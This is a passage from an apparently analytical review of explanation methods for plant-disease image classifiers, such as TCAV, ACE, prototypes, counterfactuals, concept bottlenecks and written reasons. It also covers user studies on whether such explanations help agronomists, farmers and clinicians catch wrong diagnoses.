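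The agar is closer to the real problem because it arose by accident in images of diseased leaves. But it lay outside the tissue, so a physiologist could mark it. A mask can't isolate a bluish cast because the cast also colours the lesions.

Clark and colleagues tested a false lightness cue by darkening half of their animal pictures and lightening half of their vehicle pictures. The resulting networks ranked an animal and a vehicle correctly 97% of the time, but only 64% when lightness was no longer associated with the class. The networks received hue, lightness and saturation as separate inputs, so a heat map could in principle have revealed their reliance on lightness. But lightness had nearly the same share of the importance in networks that had learned the cue as in those that hadn't. Ordinary leaf maps combine the colour channels into one value per pixel, so they are even less likely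 to reveal a colour cast.

In Dembinsky and colleagues' experiments, correcting for colour casts gave the weakest and least consistent improvements, because the clothing kept its tint after it was cut out of the image. Removing the paper behind a leaf would likewise leave any tint on the leaf itself.

Varying the colour cast within each class works much better. Clark and colleagues also trained networks on a set in which equal shares of animals and vehicles were darker or lighter than normal. These networks ranked about 89% of pairs correctly whether lightness favoured one class, varied at random or stayed normal. This supports Noyan's advice to vary the light across the classes when photographing leaves. Recolouring existing pictures at random is easier but riskier, because a strong change of tint could hide yellowing, which is a symptom. Small shifts applied to the whole picture would at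 least preserve the contrast between a lesion and the tissue around it.

Even a color cast added on purpose is simpler than a real change in the weather, which also alters shadows, gloss and sharpness. In a more realistic experiment, a developer would edit real leaf photographs so that the early blight pictures appear to have been taken on a cloudy afternoon, then train a network on the full set. The developer could then edit pictures of healthy leaves in the same way and count how many the network labels as early blight. That count would measure the network's reliance on the lighting, and any explanation method could be judged against it.

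## Explanations by named symptoms, example images and words

Heat maps show where in an image the evidence for a network's diagnosis lies. Other methods are meant to identify that evidence by naming a symptom, showing a second image or generating a sentence. These explanations are easier to understand than heat maps, but each covers only part of the calculation that leads to the label.

### Testing a network for a symptom

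TCAV (testing with concept activation vectors) measures whether a concept chosen by the user, such as "concentric rings", pushes a class score up. As Amara and colleagues describe it, the method has five steps:

1. Collect pictures that show the concept, and random pictures for comparison.
2. Run both groups through the network as far as one chosen layer, and record the layer's values.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The vector v at right angles to its boundary, on the side of the concept pictures, is the concept's direction.
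4. For every picture of the class, calculate how fast the class score changes when the layer's values move along v.
5. Count the pictures in which the score rises.

In symbols, with h for the class score as a function of the layer's values:

S(picture) = ∇h · v

TCAV score = number of pictures with S > 0 / number of pictures in the class

The user repeats this with several random groups and also with directions that separate one random group from another. The user then runs a t-test to check whether the concept's scores differ from those of the random directions.

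Unlike a heat map, TCAV can in principle distinguish rings from brown color, since a user can collect examples of each. But the direction for a concept captures whatever separates its examples from the comparison pictures. If all the ringed patches are brown and the random comparison pictures are not, the direction for "rings" will partly represent brown color. Plain brown patches would make a better comparison group.

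### A score of 1.0

The TCAV score is a share of pictures, so it doesn't show how much the concept matters. Suppose a class has five pictures of early blight, and a user tests two concepts:

| Concept | Change in the class score, S, for each picture | TCAV score | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grey paper | 0.01, 0.02, 0.01, 0.01, 0.02 | 1.0 | 0.014 |
| Rings | 2.4, 3.1, 2.8, 1.9, −0.2 | 0.8 | 2.0 |

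The paper gets the perfect score, although the rings have more than a hundred times its average effect.

In some networks the score is nearly meaningless. Toda and Okura's classifier multiplies its final averages by fixed weights, so the gradient at that layer is the same for every picture. Every concept therefore scores exactly 0 or 1, and a random direction has about an even chance of scoring 1. The t-test helps somewhat, because only a real concept should score 1 in run after run. But the test can't distinguish a tiny, consistent effect from a large one.

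Like a heat map, a high score for one disease doesn't show why the network preferred that disease to another, because rings may raise the scores of early blight and target spot equally.

### Concepts found automatically in PlantVillage

Collecting examples takes work, and users may not think of the concept that matters. In 2023, Amara and colleagues tested leaf classifiers for concepts they had picked themselves, such as blotchiness and wrinkledness. In 2024 they switched to ACE (automated concept-based explanation), which extracts concepts from the images. ACE cuts the pictures of a class into patches at three levels of detail and enlarges every patch to the network's input size. It then groups patches that produce similar values in a chosen layer, drops the outliers and calculates a TCAV score for each group.

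A person names the groups ACE finds by looking at some of the patches and deciding that they show, for example, lesions or veins, so each name is an interpretation. Enlarging the patches also discards the original size of the spots, which helps distinguish Septoria from early blight.

One study applied ACE to an InceptionV3 network that labelled 95% of its PlantVillage test pictures correctly. For diseased classes, many high-scoring concepts were spots, blotches and discoloured tissue. In black rot, patches with spots scored much higher than unaffected parts of the leaf. The concepts for late blight differed between crops, and were mostly pale green patches with grey and light brown spots on tomato and dark brown patches on potato.

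For healthy classes, the top concepts were often patches of leaf with different vein patterns. Amara and colleagues call this promising because experts use veins to identify plants. Lee and colleagues, whose networks also responded to veins, considered this a fault because veins identify the crop but not its health. Healthy blueberry, one of the main examples, is among the PlantVillage classes that a network can label from the crop alone.

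Other high-scoring concepts came from outside the leaf. The background was light purple in apple scab pictures and a darker grey-brown in pictures of tomato leaves with spider mites. Shadows beside the leaf appeared among the concepts for black rot and for healthy tomato and blueberry. Amara and colleagues suspect the network could confuse dark shadows with dark lesions.

Amara and colleagues also looked at the classes the network recognised worst, including tomato early blight, where it recognised only 59% of the pictures, and apple scab, where it recognised 74%. The top concepts in the worst classes mostly showed background, and they conclude that attention to the background contributed to the errors. This doesn't clearly follow, because the test pictures came from the same collection as the training pictures, so a background peculiar to one disease should have helped the network recognise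 it. A background shared by two diseases would cause errors, but testing that explanation requires checking which classes the network confused. TCAV also pools the correctly and incorrectly labelled pictures of a class, so its scores can't show what was different about the errors.

The only check on these findings was the t-test built into the method. Amara and colleagues treat a score of 1.0 as proof that a concept was highly influential, but the table above shows that it isn't. They report no tests with altered backgrounds and no ratings of the concepts by plant pathologists. Noyan's eight-pixel experiment makes a background cue more believable, but doesn't show that this network used one. Swapping the background paper between the apple scab and spider mite pictures would be a fairly quick way to test whether it did.

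### What single feature maps respond to

Another approach is to identify what each feature map inside the network detects. In *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction*, Dalal, Das and Akkamahadevi (2026) ran the small patches from the earlier study of background dependence through four CNNs. They recorded the average of each feature map, which they call a neuron, at three depths. Their five image collections included two of leaf diseases, in cassava and sugarcane, but not PlantVillage.

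They described every patch by 338 measurements of edges, texture, brightness and similar features. For each selected neuron and each family of measurements, a program searched for a rule, such as "this texture value lies between 0.105 and 0.150", that separated patches with a strong response from patches with a weak one. They then tested the rule on patches held back from the search. A neuron–feature pair counted as validated if the neuron responded significantly more to patches that fit the rule and the difference was at least medium in size. With the smallest difference that qualifies, a patch that fits the rule gets the stronger response in only about two out of three comparisons with a patch that doesn't.

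Of 105,000 combinations, 48,013 reached the statistical test and 13,164 passed, or 27.4% of those tested. Chance alone would make about 2,400 of these tests significant at the 5% level, so most of the associations are probably real. But 27.4% is not the share of neurons now understood, because one neuron can appear in several pairs and a rule about texture values is still far from identifying a named symptom.

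Middle layers had the highest average rate, 40.2%, compared with 26.9% in the layers after them and 12.0% in deep layers. Part of this gap comes from the study's design. Dalal and colleagues asked a language model which measurements suited which layers, and they tested the two most successful families, edges and a set of texture filters, only in the middle layers. Another texture family, tested at all three depths, still fell from 55.2% to 46.6% and then 33.6%, so some of the decline is real. That decline may only mean that simple measurements can't describe what deep layers detect. For example, a deep feature map could respond to a whole early blight lesion, and none of the 338 measurements corresponds to one.

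The validation rates also didn't follow how well networks could classify the patches:

| Collection | Patch accuracy above chance, in points | Validated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Crops and weeds | 41.1 | 29.0% |
| Weed spraying | 20.2 | 22.0% |
| Cassava diseases | 13.6 | 19.2% |
| Sugarcane diseases | 7.8 | 40.5% |
| Flowers | 0.7 | 28.0% |

Dalal and colleagues conclude that how much a network depends on the background is separate from how easily its neurons can be described. Five collections are too few to rule out a relationship, and unequal class sizes inflated some of the patch accuracies, particularly cassava's. Still, a developer shouldn't judge whether a network relies on false cues by how many of its neurons can be described.

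These rules describe how patches relate to neurons, but not how neurons relate to the label. Dalal and colleagues favoured neurons whose responses correlated with the network's confidence, but they acknowledge that these associations don't establish what influences its decisions. They suggest changing the features and observing the effect on the predictions, a step also missing from the ACE study.

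### Comparing a leaf with stored examples

A prototype network stores something typical of each class and assigns a new leaf to the class it most resembles. A grower uses a field guide in a similar way. If the stored item is a patch of a real photograph, the app can show it next to the leaf so the grower can compare them.

Not every network with prototypes can do this. Jansi and Kavitha (2026), in *EfficientNet-CBAM-prototype*, trained one on ten tomato classes from PlantVillage, and it labelled 98.6% of 500 test pictures correctly. The network turns a photograph into a list of 256 numbers, z. Its prototype P for a class is another such list, a running average over the training pictures:

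new P = 0.9 × old P + 0.1 × average z of that class in the current batch

The network compares z with every prototype by cosine similarity, which is highest when the two lists have the same proportions, and converts the similarities into probabilities. Each prototype is an averaged list of 256 numbers, so a user cannot view it as an image. An app could add a display of the training photographs closest to a prototype, but the network would not use them to classify the leaf.

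Even with a real picture as the prototype, the explanation covers only the last step. It shows that the network found two leaves similar, and the user has to guess in what respect. Suppose the list has just two numbers, one for lesions and one for grey paper. The new leaf has (2, 2) and the early blight prototype has (1, 3). Their cosine similarity is:

(2 × 1 + 2 × 3) / (√8 × √10) = 8 / 8.94 = 0.89

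Of the 8 in the numerator, 2 comes from the lesions and 6 from the paper. A grower who saw the two photographs side by side would notice the matching spots and approve. Because the similarity is a sum, a developer could report these shares, but someone would first have to work out what each of the 256 numbers represents.

### Drawing a healthier leaf

A counterfactual image is an altered version of the photograph that the network classifies differently. It shows *how* the leaf would have to change for the diagnosis to change, and it can show properties, such as overall colour, that have no particular location.

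In *Explaining in Style* (2021), Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues made such images for a network that sorts PlantVillage leaves into healthy and sick. Their method, StylEx, trains a generator, a second network that redraws each leaf from a list of numbers. Training penalises the generator if the classifier's output for the redrawn leaf differs from that for the original, so the generator has to preserve the details that affect the classifier's output. A search program then changes one number at a time, reruns the classifier and keeps the numbers that shift the class score most on average.

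A person still has to name the attribute each number controls. Lang and colleagues named the top two for leaves "Base leaf color" and "Rotten Apex". Changing up to ten such attributes reversed the classifier's answer for 91.2% of 1,000 pictures, compared with 58.2% when the generator was trained without the classifier.

This is better evidence than a heat map, because the researchers edited the image and ran the classifier again. But the method can show only what the generator can draw, and an edit may change more than its name suggests. "Base leaf color" could be yellowing, which is a symptom, or warm lighting, which isn't. To tell which, a developer could check whether the paper behind the leaf also changes colour. *Explaining in Style* states that its method explains what a classifier learned, not what the disease really looks like.

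In the StylEx user study, people watched short animations of the changes and had to match those that showed the same attribute. For leaves, they were right 91.6% of the time with StylEx and 91% with an older method. Yet the older method's attributes reversed the classifier's answer in only 14.6% of pictures. People can therefore find an attribute clear even when it has little effect on the classifier's decision.

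The training code was not available, so the researchers behind *[Re] Explaining in Style*, a replication study, had to write their own.

Kazimi, Allada and Yanardag (2024), in *Explaining in Diffusion*, avoid training a new generator for every classifier. A vision-language model lists attributes that leaves can have. An image editor that follows written instructions adds each attribute to a set of photographs, and the average class score on the edited photographs shows the attribute's effect. For plant health, this method found finer attributes than StylEx had, such as the colour of the leaf veins. Nobody has to guess what an attribute is, because it is named before it is tested. However, the method can find only attributes on the list, and a model asked for attributes of leaves may never propose "grey paper".

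A generator can also add signs of disease that come from its own training rather than from the classifier. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) tries to avoid this by calculating the change from the classifier alone. It leaves for later work the question of whether clinicians find the images useful.

### Building the explanation into the network

All the methods so far, except prototypes, add an explanation to a finished network. The alternative is to build a network whose own calculation people can follow. One design is the concept bottleneck model, which first scores a set of named concepts and then calculates the label from those scores alone. A hypothetical leaf might get 0.9 for rings, 0.8 for yellow edges and 0.1 for black dots. If the weights for early blight are 3, 1 and −2, the class score is:

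3 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.8 − 2 × 0.1 = 3.3

An adviser who sees no rings on the leaf can set the first value to 0, and the score drops to 0.6.

The argument for such models is that an explanation added afterwards is simpler than the network, so it must be wrong about some pictures, and the user doesn't know which. In a bottleneck model the concept scores determine the label, so there is no separate explanation method whose faithfulness needs testing.

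But this holds only from the concepts onwards. An ordinary CNN still produces the 0.9 score for rings, and if ringed leaves usually lay on grey paper in the training images, the score may reflect the paper. Concept bottleneck models also take more work to build. As Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto (2026) note in *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions*, these models need concept labels and retraining, although other models can now supply some of the labels. They may also be less accurate.

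*Achieving Explainability for Plant Disease Classification with Disentangled Variational Autoencoders* (Habaragamuwa, Oishi and Tanaka, 2021) offers some evidence on accuracy. Its network compresses an image of a leaf into a list of numbers and learns to redraw the image from the list. Training concentrates information about the disease in one part of the list, and the classifier receives only that part. To explain a label, the program moves the most important numbers step by step towards those of similar healthy leaves and draws the result. In these drawings, the brown patches shrink and the green areas grow.

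They compared it with VGG-11, an ordinary CNN, on PlantVillage leaves with the backgrounds removed:

| Leaves | Test pictures | VGG-11 | Explainable network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grape, 4 classes | 120 | 97.5% | 95.0% |
| Apple, 4 classes | 120 | 96.7% | 88.3% |
| Potato, 3 classes | 90 | 98.9% | 88.9% |
| Grape, 2 classes | 60 | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| Apple, 2 classes | 60 | 91.7% | 91.7% |
| Potato, 2 classes | 60 | 100.0% | 98.3% |

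According to the paper's abstract, the method doesn't sacrifice accuracy. That claim is fair for two classes, where a single picture changes accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, but not for apple or potato with more than two classes. Much longer training narrowed the accuracy gap but didn't close it.

Habaragamuwa and colleagues attribute the loss on apple to small spots and sharp edges. The more strongly they forced the numbers to represent separate features, the more fine detail disappeared from the redrawn leaves. With only 20 numbers, the redrawn leaves showed a clear change from yellow to green, but accuracy was lower than with 320, which made the features harder to make out. In one series meant to turn a leaf with apple rust into a healthy one, signs of another disease also appeared.

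Part of the network also can't be read directly. The final classifier has three layers, and the program explains it with a local linear approximation modelled on LIME. The drawings show what usually goes with a number in the training pictures, which may not be what the network detected on this leaf. For example, if most diseased leaves were photographed under cloud, one number could respond to the bluish light while the drawing showed spots fading as the number changed.

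NARO, the Japanese research organisation where they work, was less cautious about a related system for potatoes. In *Development of new AI that can visualize image features*, NARO concludes that the system had learned the disease correctly, since the symptom disappeared in the generated healthy leaf. But any decent generator of healthy leaves will leave out the symptoms. A better test would remove only the spots from a photograph, then change only the light, and compare how each change affects the diagnosis.

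In medical imaging, *Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical Image Classifiers that Provide Explainability and Uncertainty* (2025) uses the image generator itself as the classifier. The model reconstructs an image once for each possible condition and chooses the condition with the smallest error. It can also redraw a melanoma as healthy skin. A reader can easily follow the comparison of errors, but not how the network produces each reconstruction.

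### Reasons in words

Vision-language models can name a disease and describe in sentences the rings and yellow edges that support the diagnosis. This is the most natural kind of explanation for a grower, but it is also the easiest to produce without any connection to what determined the diagnosis, because a model that has answered "early blight" can simply list the known symptoms of that disease.

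Mahmood, Yu and Anwer (2026), in *AgriChain*, trained a small model of this kind on about 11,000 leaf pictures with written reasons. To draft the reasons, they gave GPT-4o the correct label and asked whether the visible symptoms supported it, leaving it free to disagree. An agricultural engineer then corrected the drafts. The trained model named the right disease in 73.1% of 1,000 test pictures, up from 14.4% before training. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of three general models from 2024 and 2025, was right in 55.8%.

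Mahmood and colleagues credit the written reasons for the improvement and suggest that the reasons steer the model away from false cues. The comparison can't establish either claim, because none of the other models had trained on these pictures and it leaves out the obvious control, the same model trained on the labels alone.

The output format puts the diagnosis first, then the confidence, then the reasons. A language model writes from left to right, so the reasons can't have influenced the diagnosis and are a justification written afterwards. Training on reasons may still have changed how the model processes pictures.

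Mahmood and colleagues list "faithfulness" among their six criteria for good reasons, but they define it as the reasoning supporting the final answer, which is a test of consistency. A paragraph about concentric rings supports "early blight" whether the model responded to the rings or to the paper behind the leaf. The other criteria, such as factual accuracy and coherence, also concern the text. Mahmood and colleagues do cite earlier work on language models that found written reasoning may only partly reflect a model's internal process.

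An accurate description of a leaf's symptoms is also a poor guide to whether the diagnosis is right. *Thinking Like a Botanist* (Arman, 2026) tested leading models on a benchmark of 24,950 plant pictures and found that they described visible symptoms adequately but struggled to diagnose accurately. Guiding the models through a structured series of questions improved their diagnoses.

Yamauchi and colleagues tested more directly, on everyday photographs rather than leaves, whether a phrase that describes a picture also describes what changes a classifier's score. Like TCAV, their method measures whether the class score rises along a direction inside the classifier, but it gets that direction from a phrase instead of example pictures. They used CLIP, a model that places matching pictures and phrases close together, to translate each phrase into a direction.

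An existing method picks the phrase that best matches the picture. Across five networks, its first choice pointed in a direction that lowered the class score in 35–49% of cases. Phrases drawn at random from the same list did so in 62–86%, so matching the picture helps, but not nearly enough to trust the result. The rate for Yamauchi and colleagues' own method was at most about 4%, which is less impressive than it sounds because the method selects phrases by the same quantity that the test measures.

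Some of the phrases the method chose described the animal's surroundings. It gave "glass aquarium" for a goldfish and "wetland habitat" for a jay that the network had mistaken for a little blue heron, which fits the wetlands in most of the heron training pictures. A leaf classifier that relied on the background of its photos might produce "grey paper", if that phrase were on the list. A rising score shows only what adding more of the feature would do, so it doesn't prove that the feature contributed to this particular answer or that the phrase explains it.

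Covering part of the picture can't replace this kind of test. Yamauchi and colleagues point out that "snake body" and "scaly texture" occupy nearly the same pixels, so hiding them can't show which phrase was right. "Brown" and "ringed" overlap in the same way on a leaf. An editor could smooth away the rings and keep the brown. If the model relied on the rings, its confidence in early blight should then fall.

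To test whether a vision-language model's explanations reveal its use of false cues, a developer could train the model on leaves with a planted mark, confirm that the mark changes its diagnosis, and read the reasons it gives. If it describes concentric rings on a healthy leaf that carries the mark, those reasons aren't what led to the diagnosis.

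## What growers and advisers do with explanations

An app that lists concentric rings and yellow edges as its reasons will probably make a grower more willing to accept a diagnosis of early blight, which helps if the diagnosis is right but does harm if it is wrong. Appropriate reliance means accepting a program's right answers and rejecting its wrong ones. People can like an explanation, or trust the program more because of it, without getting better at judging which answers to accept.

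Suppose an app makes 100 diagnoses and 10 are wrong. A grower who sees only the label accepts 80% of the right diagnoses and 80% of the wrong ones. The grower sends the other leaves to a laboratory, which charges $20 and always finds the true disease. Acting on a wrong diagnosis costs $500 in wasted spray and lost crop.

| | Right diagnoses accepted | Wrong diagnoses accepted | Laboratory tests | Total cost |
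|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 72 of 90 | 8 of 10 | 20 | $4,400 |
| With a persuasive explanation | 81 of 90 | 9 of 10 | 10 | $4,700 |
| With an explanation that exposes errors | 85 of 90 | 3 of 10 | 12 | $1,740 |

The persuasive explanation raises acceptance of right and wrong diagnoses by the same ten percentage points. It saves the grower $200 in tests but leads them to accept one more wrong diagnosis, leaving them $300 worse off. If an error cost only $100, the grower would be $100 better off, but a note saying that the app is right nine times in ten might have had the same effect.

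Papers on leaf classifiers tend to treat more trust as a benefit in itself. *TeaLeafVision* (2026) reports that Grad-CAM marked the damaged parts of tea leaves and that covering those parts lowered the network's confidence. It concludes that this transparency increases trust and helps farmers understand the predictions. The covering test is decent evidence of what the network relies on, but it doesn't show whether farmers trust or understand the predictions more.

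Asking people about trust doesn't solve the problem either. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students with computer vision experience rated heat maps of clothing and everyday objects on statements including "Based on this explanation, I trust the model's classification." A high average rating would be a good sign only if the students trusted the wrong classifications less than the right ones.

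### Nine agronomists and a wrong diagnosis

At least one trial has tested explanations on people who diagnose crops for a living. In *Design Principles for Explainable AI in Smart Farming*, a master's dissertation from Portugal, Sequeira (2025) tested a diagnosis tool on nine agronomy professionals, seven of whom worked mainly with vineyards. They had an average of 7.3 years' experience. Each participant judged three leaves, from a grape, a potato and an apple plant. One leaf came with the label only, one with a Grad-CAM map and one with a picture of a similar leaf that had the same diagnosis. The order varied between participants. Sequeira included wrong diagnoses to see who would reject them.

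| | Label only | Heat map | Similar leaf |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence in the decision (1–7) | 5.10 | 5.60 | 5.90 |
| Trust (1–5) | 3.65 | 3.89 | 3.98 |
| Mental effort (1–9) | 2.78 | 2.89 | 2.56 |
| People who ranked it first | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Wrong diagnosis rejected | 0% | 0% | 33% |

The heat map made the agronomists more confident but didn't help any of them catch the error. One mistook it for a temperature map. Showing them a similar leaf worked better, presumably because an agronomist can compare two leaves and notice that the spots don't match.

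As Sequeira acknowledges, the study is too small to support firm conclusions. With nine participants, 33% is at most three people. A trial would need about 80 judgements of wrong diagnoses in each group to have a good chance of detecting a rise in rejections from 20% to 40%. Sequeira also doesn't report how often people rejected the right diagnoses, so the similar leaf may have made some of them more suspicious of diagnoses in general. And since nobody rejected the wrong diagnosis when they saw only the label, the study couldn't have shown that the heat map made people less likely to reject it.

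Porfírio, Santos and Madeira (2026), in *From Explanation to Action*, also report on nine professional agronomists and warn that abstract heat maps "risk reinforcing automation bias", the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough scrutiny. Santos and Madeira supervised Sequeira's dissertation, and this is very probably the same study, so it shouldn't count as a second confirmation. The warning is plausible, but a trial in which the plain label also misled everyone can't show that heat maps made the bias worse.

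In their comments, which are easier to interpret, the agronomists treated the diagnosis as a second opinion and wanted to know what to do next. One asked, in effect, what use the name of the disease was without a treatment. Several wanted a chatbot they could ask for advice or more example pictures.

The same three researchers held a focus group with four senior agronomists and nine students for *Situational Vulnerability and Social Firewalls* (Porfírio, Santos and Madeira, 2026). None of the participants used such tools in their work, so their answers are predictions of how they would behave. One expert said that if a heat map marked mildew and the vines showed none, the explanation had failed. But the experts expected to rely on the machine when a disease was rare, and they expected a confidence score of 95% to make even experienced people doubt what they saw. This is worrying because people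 would defer most on the diseases they know least about, and a classifier may well have been trained on few pictures of those diseases.

Liability kept the agronomists careful, because a farmer who loses a crop will blame the adviser rather than the software. The group expected this caution to fade after a year or so of good results, so one student suggested borrowing a remedy from factories and confirming at least 15 of every 100 diagnoses in the field.

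If 10 of the 100 are wrong and somebody picks the 15 at random, the checks have an 82% chance of catching at least one error but will catch only 1.5 of the 10 on average. They are mainly useful for measuring the app's accuracy on this farm, with these varieties and this phone, which no heat map can do.

### What farmers ask for

Most research on what farmers want from explanations concerns farm software other than tools for diagnosing leaf disease. In *Perspectives on Explanation Formats From Two Stakeholder Groups in Germany* (Girmay and Möhrle, 2025), 14 dairy farmers rated four ways of explaining a hypothetical system's warning that a cow might have mastitis, an udder infection. The formats were a sentence, rules such as a healthy range for body temperature, a comparison with the rest of the herd, and a chart of the cow's recent measurements. Thirteen people from software companies then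 guessed how farmers would rate them.

The companies preferred the rules, with 6 of 13 votes. The farmers preferred the chart, because changes in a single animal matter most for deciding on treatment. But they also trusted the chart least, giving it a median score of 2.5 out of 5, compared with 4 for the sentence and the rules. The software people had guessed 4 for the chart. Girmay and Möhrle couldn't explain the low score, and with 14 farmers it may not mean much. It is still a reason not to treat preference as a measure of trust, or either one as a measure of better decisions.

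Farmers also differ in how much they want to know. Girmay, Droste and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability Needs in Agriculture*, surveyed 40 German dairy farmers about feeding, breeding and animal health, and sorted them into five types. Fifteen farmers, across two of the types, wanted detailed reasons for a recommendation. Eight wanted just enough explanation to act on, ten wanted reasons only where they felt unsure of themselves, and seven wanted hardly any. An app could serve all of them by showing the explanation only when the user taps a button. But farmers who ask for reasons because they lack experience are also the least able to judge whether the reasons are good.

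Crop advisers seem to care about keeping control. The University of Vermont's *farm advisors trust their gut over algorithms now* describes an experiment in which more than 2,000 North American advisers chose between AI tools that varied in cost, accuracy, spatial precision, data requirements and data ownership. They preferred simple tools to extremely accurate ones that needed a lot of farm data. They also liked being able to edit recommendations and verify them in the field. The experiment didn't vary explanations, so it can't show how much advisers would give up for them.

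### Experiments outside agriculture

Other fields have larger and better-controlled studies. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, recruited 705 people online. Some judged whether emails were fraudulent, and others judged which of two species a sparrow belonged to. Each person classified ten items, two of which the program got wrong. The researchers randomly assigned people to get no help, the program's label, the label and a list showing which of six named features the program had detected, or the label and list with the option of correcting the list and seeing the label change.

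| Correct answers | No help | Label only | Label and features | Features that people can correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | 76% | 81% | 83% | 83% |
| Sparrows | 73% | 79% | 82% | 83% |

The overall differences between the three kinds of help are small, and none is statistically significant. But on the emails that the program got wrong, people who saw the features classified 68% correctly, compared with 55% for people who saw only the label. This pattern fits appropriate reliance, although the difference only just reached significance. With the sparrows, seeing the features did not significantly improve people's accuracy where the program was wrong.

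About a third of the people who could correct the features never did. In the sparrow task, those who made corrections scored 86%, significantly more than the 79% scored by people who saw only the label, but they may also have been more careful participants. They rated the program slightly lower than the label-only group did on whether it could beat a novice, so a developer who measured only trust would have picked the wrong design.

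The features resemble the named symptoms a leaf app could show. But sorting leaves into 38 classes would take many more than six features, and Bogani and colleagues caution that longer lists may overload people. They also chose sparrow pictures that showed every feature clearly, and growers can't choose their leaves that way.

*User Trust on an Explainable AI-based Medical Diagnosis Support System* (Rong, Castner and colleagues, 2022), an older and much smaller study of doctors, is harder to interpret. In it, five clinicians each received six chest X-rays. The program listed probabilities for 13 findings, such as an enlarged heart, and used them to calculate a diagnosis of pneumonia, heart failure or neither. The clinicians agreed with the diagnosis in 46.4% of cases, although it was right in about 75%. They must have rejected a right diagnosis in more than a quarter of cases, even if every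 diagnosis they accepted was right.

The clinicians could also adjust the probabilities of the findings, and changed them less when the diagnosis was wrong. The evidence is too weak to support Rong and colleagues' interpretation of this as over-reliance on the explanations, because only about eight answers concerned wrong diagnoses and the analysis counts every statistically insignificant difference as agreement. The study also had no group without explanations, so it can't show whether the list of findings made the clinicians' decisions better or worse.

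None of this tests whether a heat map contains a usable warning in the first place. Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026), in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, took people out of the experiment to find out. They trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them there, at Stanford and in Hanoi. For each finding that a network reported, they measured how strongly the heat map concentrated on the chest. They then asked how well this number, or the network's own confidence, separated right findings from wrong ones. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The CNN's scores were:

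| | Position of the heat map | Network's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Training hospital | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| Stanford | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Hanoi | 0.62 | 0.69 |

In Hanoi, 56.6% of the reported findings were wrong. Keeping only the more confident half of the findings lowered the error rate to 42.1%, while keeping the half with the best-placed heat maps lowered it to 50.3%. At the training hospital, selecting findings by their maps was slightly worse than keeping all of them. Adding the maps to a warning system based on confidence improved its score by at most about 0.01, and in Hanoi it made the CNN's warnings worse.

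This is strong evidence that a map that highlights a sensible place is no reason to believe a diagnosis, and it fits the soybean leaves that got wrong labels but good-looking maps. However, concentration on the chest is a crude measure, roughly like checking that a map marks the leaf and not the paper behind it. Also, no radiologist took part, so a trained reader might learn something from the maps that this measure doesn't capture.

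A skin lesion is probably the closest medical equivalent of a leaf spot. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that researchers at MIT, Stanford and Columbia compared diagnoses shown with only a confidence score against diagnoses explained with similar images, heat maps or a language model's explanations. The effects differed between primary care physicians and lay people, so results from agronomists may not apply to growers. Digital Health Insights (2026) reports that explanations might do more harm than good in some situations because they can be too persuasive.

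### Do users need reasons?

The usual argument for explanations is that people won't use what they can't understand. *Applications of transfer learning in sunflower disease detection*, a review, says that farmers and agronomists are unlikely to rely on a model unless they can trace and justify its decisions. Some farmers do seem reluctant to follow algorithms. In *Are Farmers Algorithm-Averse?*, a survey of 250 German farmers about fungicide advice for wheat, aversion to algorithms played an important role in whether they would use or pay for a tool. But the survey doesn't show that an explanation would or should change their minds.

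A better argument for giving reasons is that a grower in the field knows things the network doesn't, such as what the neighbouring plants look like and what the crop received last week. A reason such as "rings on the older leaves" lets the grower check the diagnosis against this knowledge, which a bare label does not. The email experiment suggests that people can sometimes use such details to catch errors. Advisers also need reasons because they are accountable to the farmer for the diagnosis, and saying that the app was 97% sure is a weak defence.

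The opposing view is that a grower needs a correct diagnosis and has little use for an explanation of how a network reached it. Sentient Media describes a Tanzanian maize farmer, Roland Daniel Sarikikya, who uses a diagnosis app called KilimoAI. He says he used to apply pesticides "randomly", and he now avoids buying chemicals he doesn't need. These benefits come from getting a diagnosis quickly. One satisfied user can't show how often the app is wrong, so this view depends on field testing.

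On this view, developers should spend their effort on accuracy under local conditions, an "unsure" answer for doubtful pictures and a way to reach a human expert. None of this requires the grower to spot the network's mistakes. In the example at the start of this section, suppose the app answers "unsure" for 20 leaves, including 5 of the 10 that it would have got wrong. The grower tests those 20 and accepts the app's labels for the rest. This costs $2,900, compared with $4,400 for the grower who saw only labels. Both paid for 20 tests, but this grower used more of them on leaves the app would have got wrong.

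The chest X-ray results support this approach but also show how much local work it takes. With thresholds set at the training hospital, the CNN detected 42% of edema cases (fluid in the lungs) there and under 1% at Stanford. It still ranked the Stanford X-rays fairly well, so Chapagai and colleagues recommend resetting the thresholds on a local sample before anyone uses such a network. A leaf app may also need its thresholds reset on a local sample before growers use it in a new region.

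Filtering diagnoses by the network's confidence also lets some errors through, as Xiang and colleagues found with diseases that their network had never seen. Referring a case to an adviser helps little where the nearest one is a day's travel away or has 2,000 other farms to look after.

The evidence favours relying first on testing and on letting the app answer "unsure", because confidence scores have had at least modest success in separating right answers from wrong ones, and heat maps have had almost none. The main weakness of this approach is that it misses errors the network makes with high confidence. Growers can sometimes catch these errors if they are told what to look for on the plant. For example, if the app says "early blight" and asks the grower to check the spots for tiny black dots, finding them would point to Septoria instead.

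Such a prompt works because it describes the disease, so it doesn't have to be faithful to the network. It would work just as well if the network had used the grey paper. It should read "check for rings" rather than "the app found rings", because the second wording is a claim about the network that might be false and would probably make the grower less inclined to look.

The same may be true of the similar leaf in Sequeira's trial. The picture could have helped by showing what the named disease looks like, in which case a photograph from any field guide would work as well. A larger trial could test this by giving one group the label alone, a second the label and a field-guide photograph, and a third the label and the network's closest match, then counting the right and wrong diagnoses each group accepts.
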